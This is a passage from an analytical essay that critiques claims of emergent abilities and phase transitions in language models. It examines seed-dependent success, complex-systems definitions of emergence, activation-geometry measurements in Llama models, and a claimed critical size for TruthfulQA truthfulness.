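In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main one. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" distinguishes the rules, because only the second gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent on such sentences. With six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent and some scored zero, so the larger networks followed a rule more consistently but did not always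 learn the right one.

Each seed gives the same training process a different start, so "basin" could have its literal meaning here, with one basin for success and one for failure. But the two groups could instead be early and late learners. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports the second reading, reporting that abilities arrive at random times, as models learn particular attention patterns, and that larger models learn these patterns faster on average. Supplying the outputs of a few attention heads could bring out an ability before the model acquired it.

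Suppose 30 per cent of small models learn a skill before training ends. If models one step larger learn twice as fast, 0.7², or 49 per cent, of them will fail and 51 per cent will succeed. At four times the speed, 76 per cent will succeed, and at eight times, 94 per cent. The success rate would rise smoothly with size even if every model eventually learned the skill. Training the failed runs for much longer would show whether they are stuck or just need more time.

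### What emergence means in complex-systems science

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling these jumps emergence. In complex-systems science, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a shorter description can predict what it does. For example, engineers can predict a fluid's flow from a few quantities, such as pressure and density, without tracking its molecules. These quantities "screen off" the molecular details, which add almost nothing to the prediction once the quantities are known. The reorganisation doesn't have to be abrupt.

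They list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present: a new organisation that arises as components are added; a rapid change, such as a phase transition, that leads to a new organisation; compressed internal representations; new building blocks for encoding regularities; and the ability to apply what was learned in one task to another. The first two explicitly require a new organisation inside the system, which a test score cannot reveal.

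Krakauer and colleagues distinguish systems by the source of their complexity. In a crystal, simple parts following simple rules produce complex properties that nobody specified. A language model absorbs complex structure from its training text, and training adjusts every weight individually. Training might therefore have programmed a new ability into the model piece by piece. They compare this with a computer program that works only once its last control loop is in place. The program's performance jumps when that loop is added, but nobody would call the result emergent.

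They also object that "scale" is not a single control parameter like temperature, because it combines a huge number of weights with a huge body of text. Du and colleagues' results partly answer this. When models shared the same text, tokenizer and design, a single number, the loss, predicted test scores about equally well at all model sizes.

Before calling an ability emergent, Krakauer and colleagues would want a small set of internal variables that explain and predict it without reference to individual weights. One of their candidates is a transformer that was trained on legal Othello moves and formed an internal representation of the board. They consider even this case uncertain. Another study described the representation as a large bag of heuristics, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

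Reducing an induction head to three growing numbers seems to meet that standard better, at least in the simplified transformer that Muşat and colleagues studied. Those numbers are enough to predict when the ability appears, so the other weights can be ignored. The example also shows that emergence in this sense doesn't require a phase transition, since the sudden change came from a slow stretch in the path of training.

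### Crystallisation between two models

Some newer papers look inside models for signs of a transition. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compares the activations of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, as they reasoned about law, science, mathematics and code. For each subject, Anderson counted how many directions were needed to cover 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. For law, the number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, which Anderson calls "crystallisation". Anderson calls science and mathematics, where the number hardly changed, "liquid", and code, where the activations formed clearer clusters, a "lattice".

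Anderson acknowledges in the paper's limitations that the data, which cover only two model sizes, can't distinguish a sharp transition from smooth compression, and suggests testing intermediate sizes. Size also may not be the only relevant difference, because the smaller model is from the Llama 3 release and the larger one is from Llama 3.1.

The measurements have two problems. Anderson counted directions at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The count for mathematics is also 501 in both models, which a program could return if it computed only 500 directions and never reached 95 per cent. If that happened here, the true counts are higher, and the apparent lack of change in mathematics is a result of the 500-direction limit.

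A similar ceiling may explain what Anderson calls untangling, a fall in the ratio of directions across all prompts to directions within a single chain of reasoning. For law, the ratio fell from 9.82 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger one. Dividing the counts across all prompts, 501 and 274, by these ratios gives about 51 directions within a chain for the smaller model and 280 for the larger one. The same calculation gives 51 for science in the smaller model and for mathematics in both, which suggests a limit of 50. If 51 is the true count for law, each chain of legal reasoning spread over more directions in the larger model, which is hard to reconcile with crystallisation.

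Anderson also reports that successive steps of the activations have an average cosine of about −0.4 in every subject and both models, and interprets this as a universal oscillation. But states drawn independently at random would give a similar average, about −0.5, through the same effect that makes randomly jittering weights seem to turn back during fine-tuning.

### A critical size for truthfulness

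*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compares the scores of many more models, 63 from 16 families, on two tests. One is HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a described event. The other tests whether a model repeats false claims that people commonly make, so a model can score low without lying. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced the second test, reports that the largest model in one family was 17 per cent less truthful than a model 60 times smaller.

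Amin divides the change in the TruthfulQA score between neighbouring model sizes by the change in the HellaSwag score. In most families, this ratio, called the coupling, is negative for small models and positive for larger ones. A negative coupling means that the TruthfulQA score falls as the HellaSwag score rises. The critical size is where the coupling crosses zero. Amin estimates it at 3.5 billion weights for the Pythia family, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion.

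A change of sign is not a phase transition. Any smooth U-shaped curve has a lowest point, where its slope passes through zero. Amin's own formula for the coupling is

γ = γ₀ log₁₀(N/N_c),

where N_c is the critical size and γ₀ a constant for each family. Plotted against the logarithm of N, this is a straight line through zero, with no jump or kink, although Amin describes the transition as sharp.

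The critical size is also uncertain. The interval extends beyond the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion weights, so Pythia may never reach its critical size. Amin reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores and describes it as the relationship below the critical size, but elsewhere says it covers all eight Pythia models. If it covers all eight, a straight falling line accounts for 98 per cent of the variation, which leaves little room for a reversal in the two models above 3.5 billion weights. In Amin's work on the models' activations, the critical Pythia model has 1 billion weights, and in one analysis the sign changes at 410 million.

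Amin cites OLMo, a model family from another laboratory, as independent confirmation. OLMo scored 31.1 per cent on TruthfulQA at both 1 and 7 billion weights, while its HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points. The resulting coupling of zero describes the whole interval between the two sizes, but Amin assigns it to the 1-billion model. Amin also used OLMo's scores to calibrate the predicted boundary, so OLMo's position on that boundary does not confirm the prediction.

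In other families, the critical size ranges from 0.12 billion weights for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. Qwen3 and Phi show no sign change. Amin says that a family of at least five models between 0.1 and 10 billion weights with no sign change would weaken the claim. Qwen3, with five models, comes close to meeting this condition, but Amin counts it as a success, arguing that better training data moved the critical size below the smallest model. If a missing sign change can be explained this way, few results could count against the claim.

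Amin also fits a differential equation that treats the logarithm of model size as time, and reports a fixed point for OPT. The equation may summarise the scores well, but separately trained models have no update rule that could bring them to a fixed point.

The U-shape may have a simpler explanation. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to count, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider, because the share of successful runs dipped. The successful runs themselves kept improving with width. Amin's data include only one model at each size, so they can't show whether truthfulness follows the same pattern.
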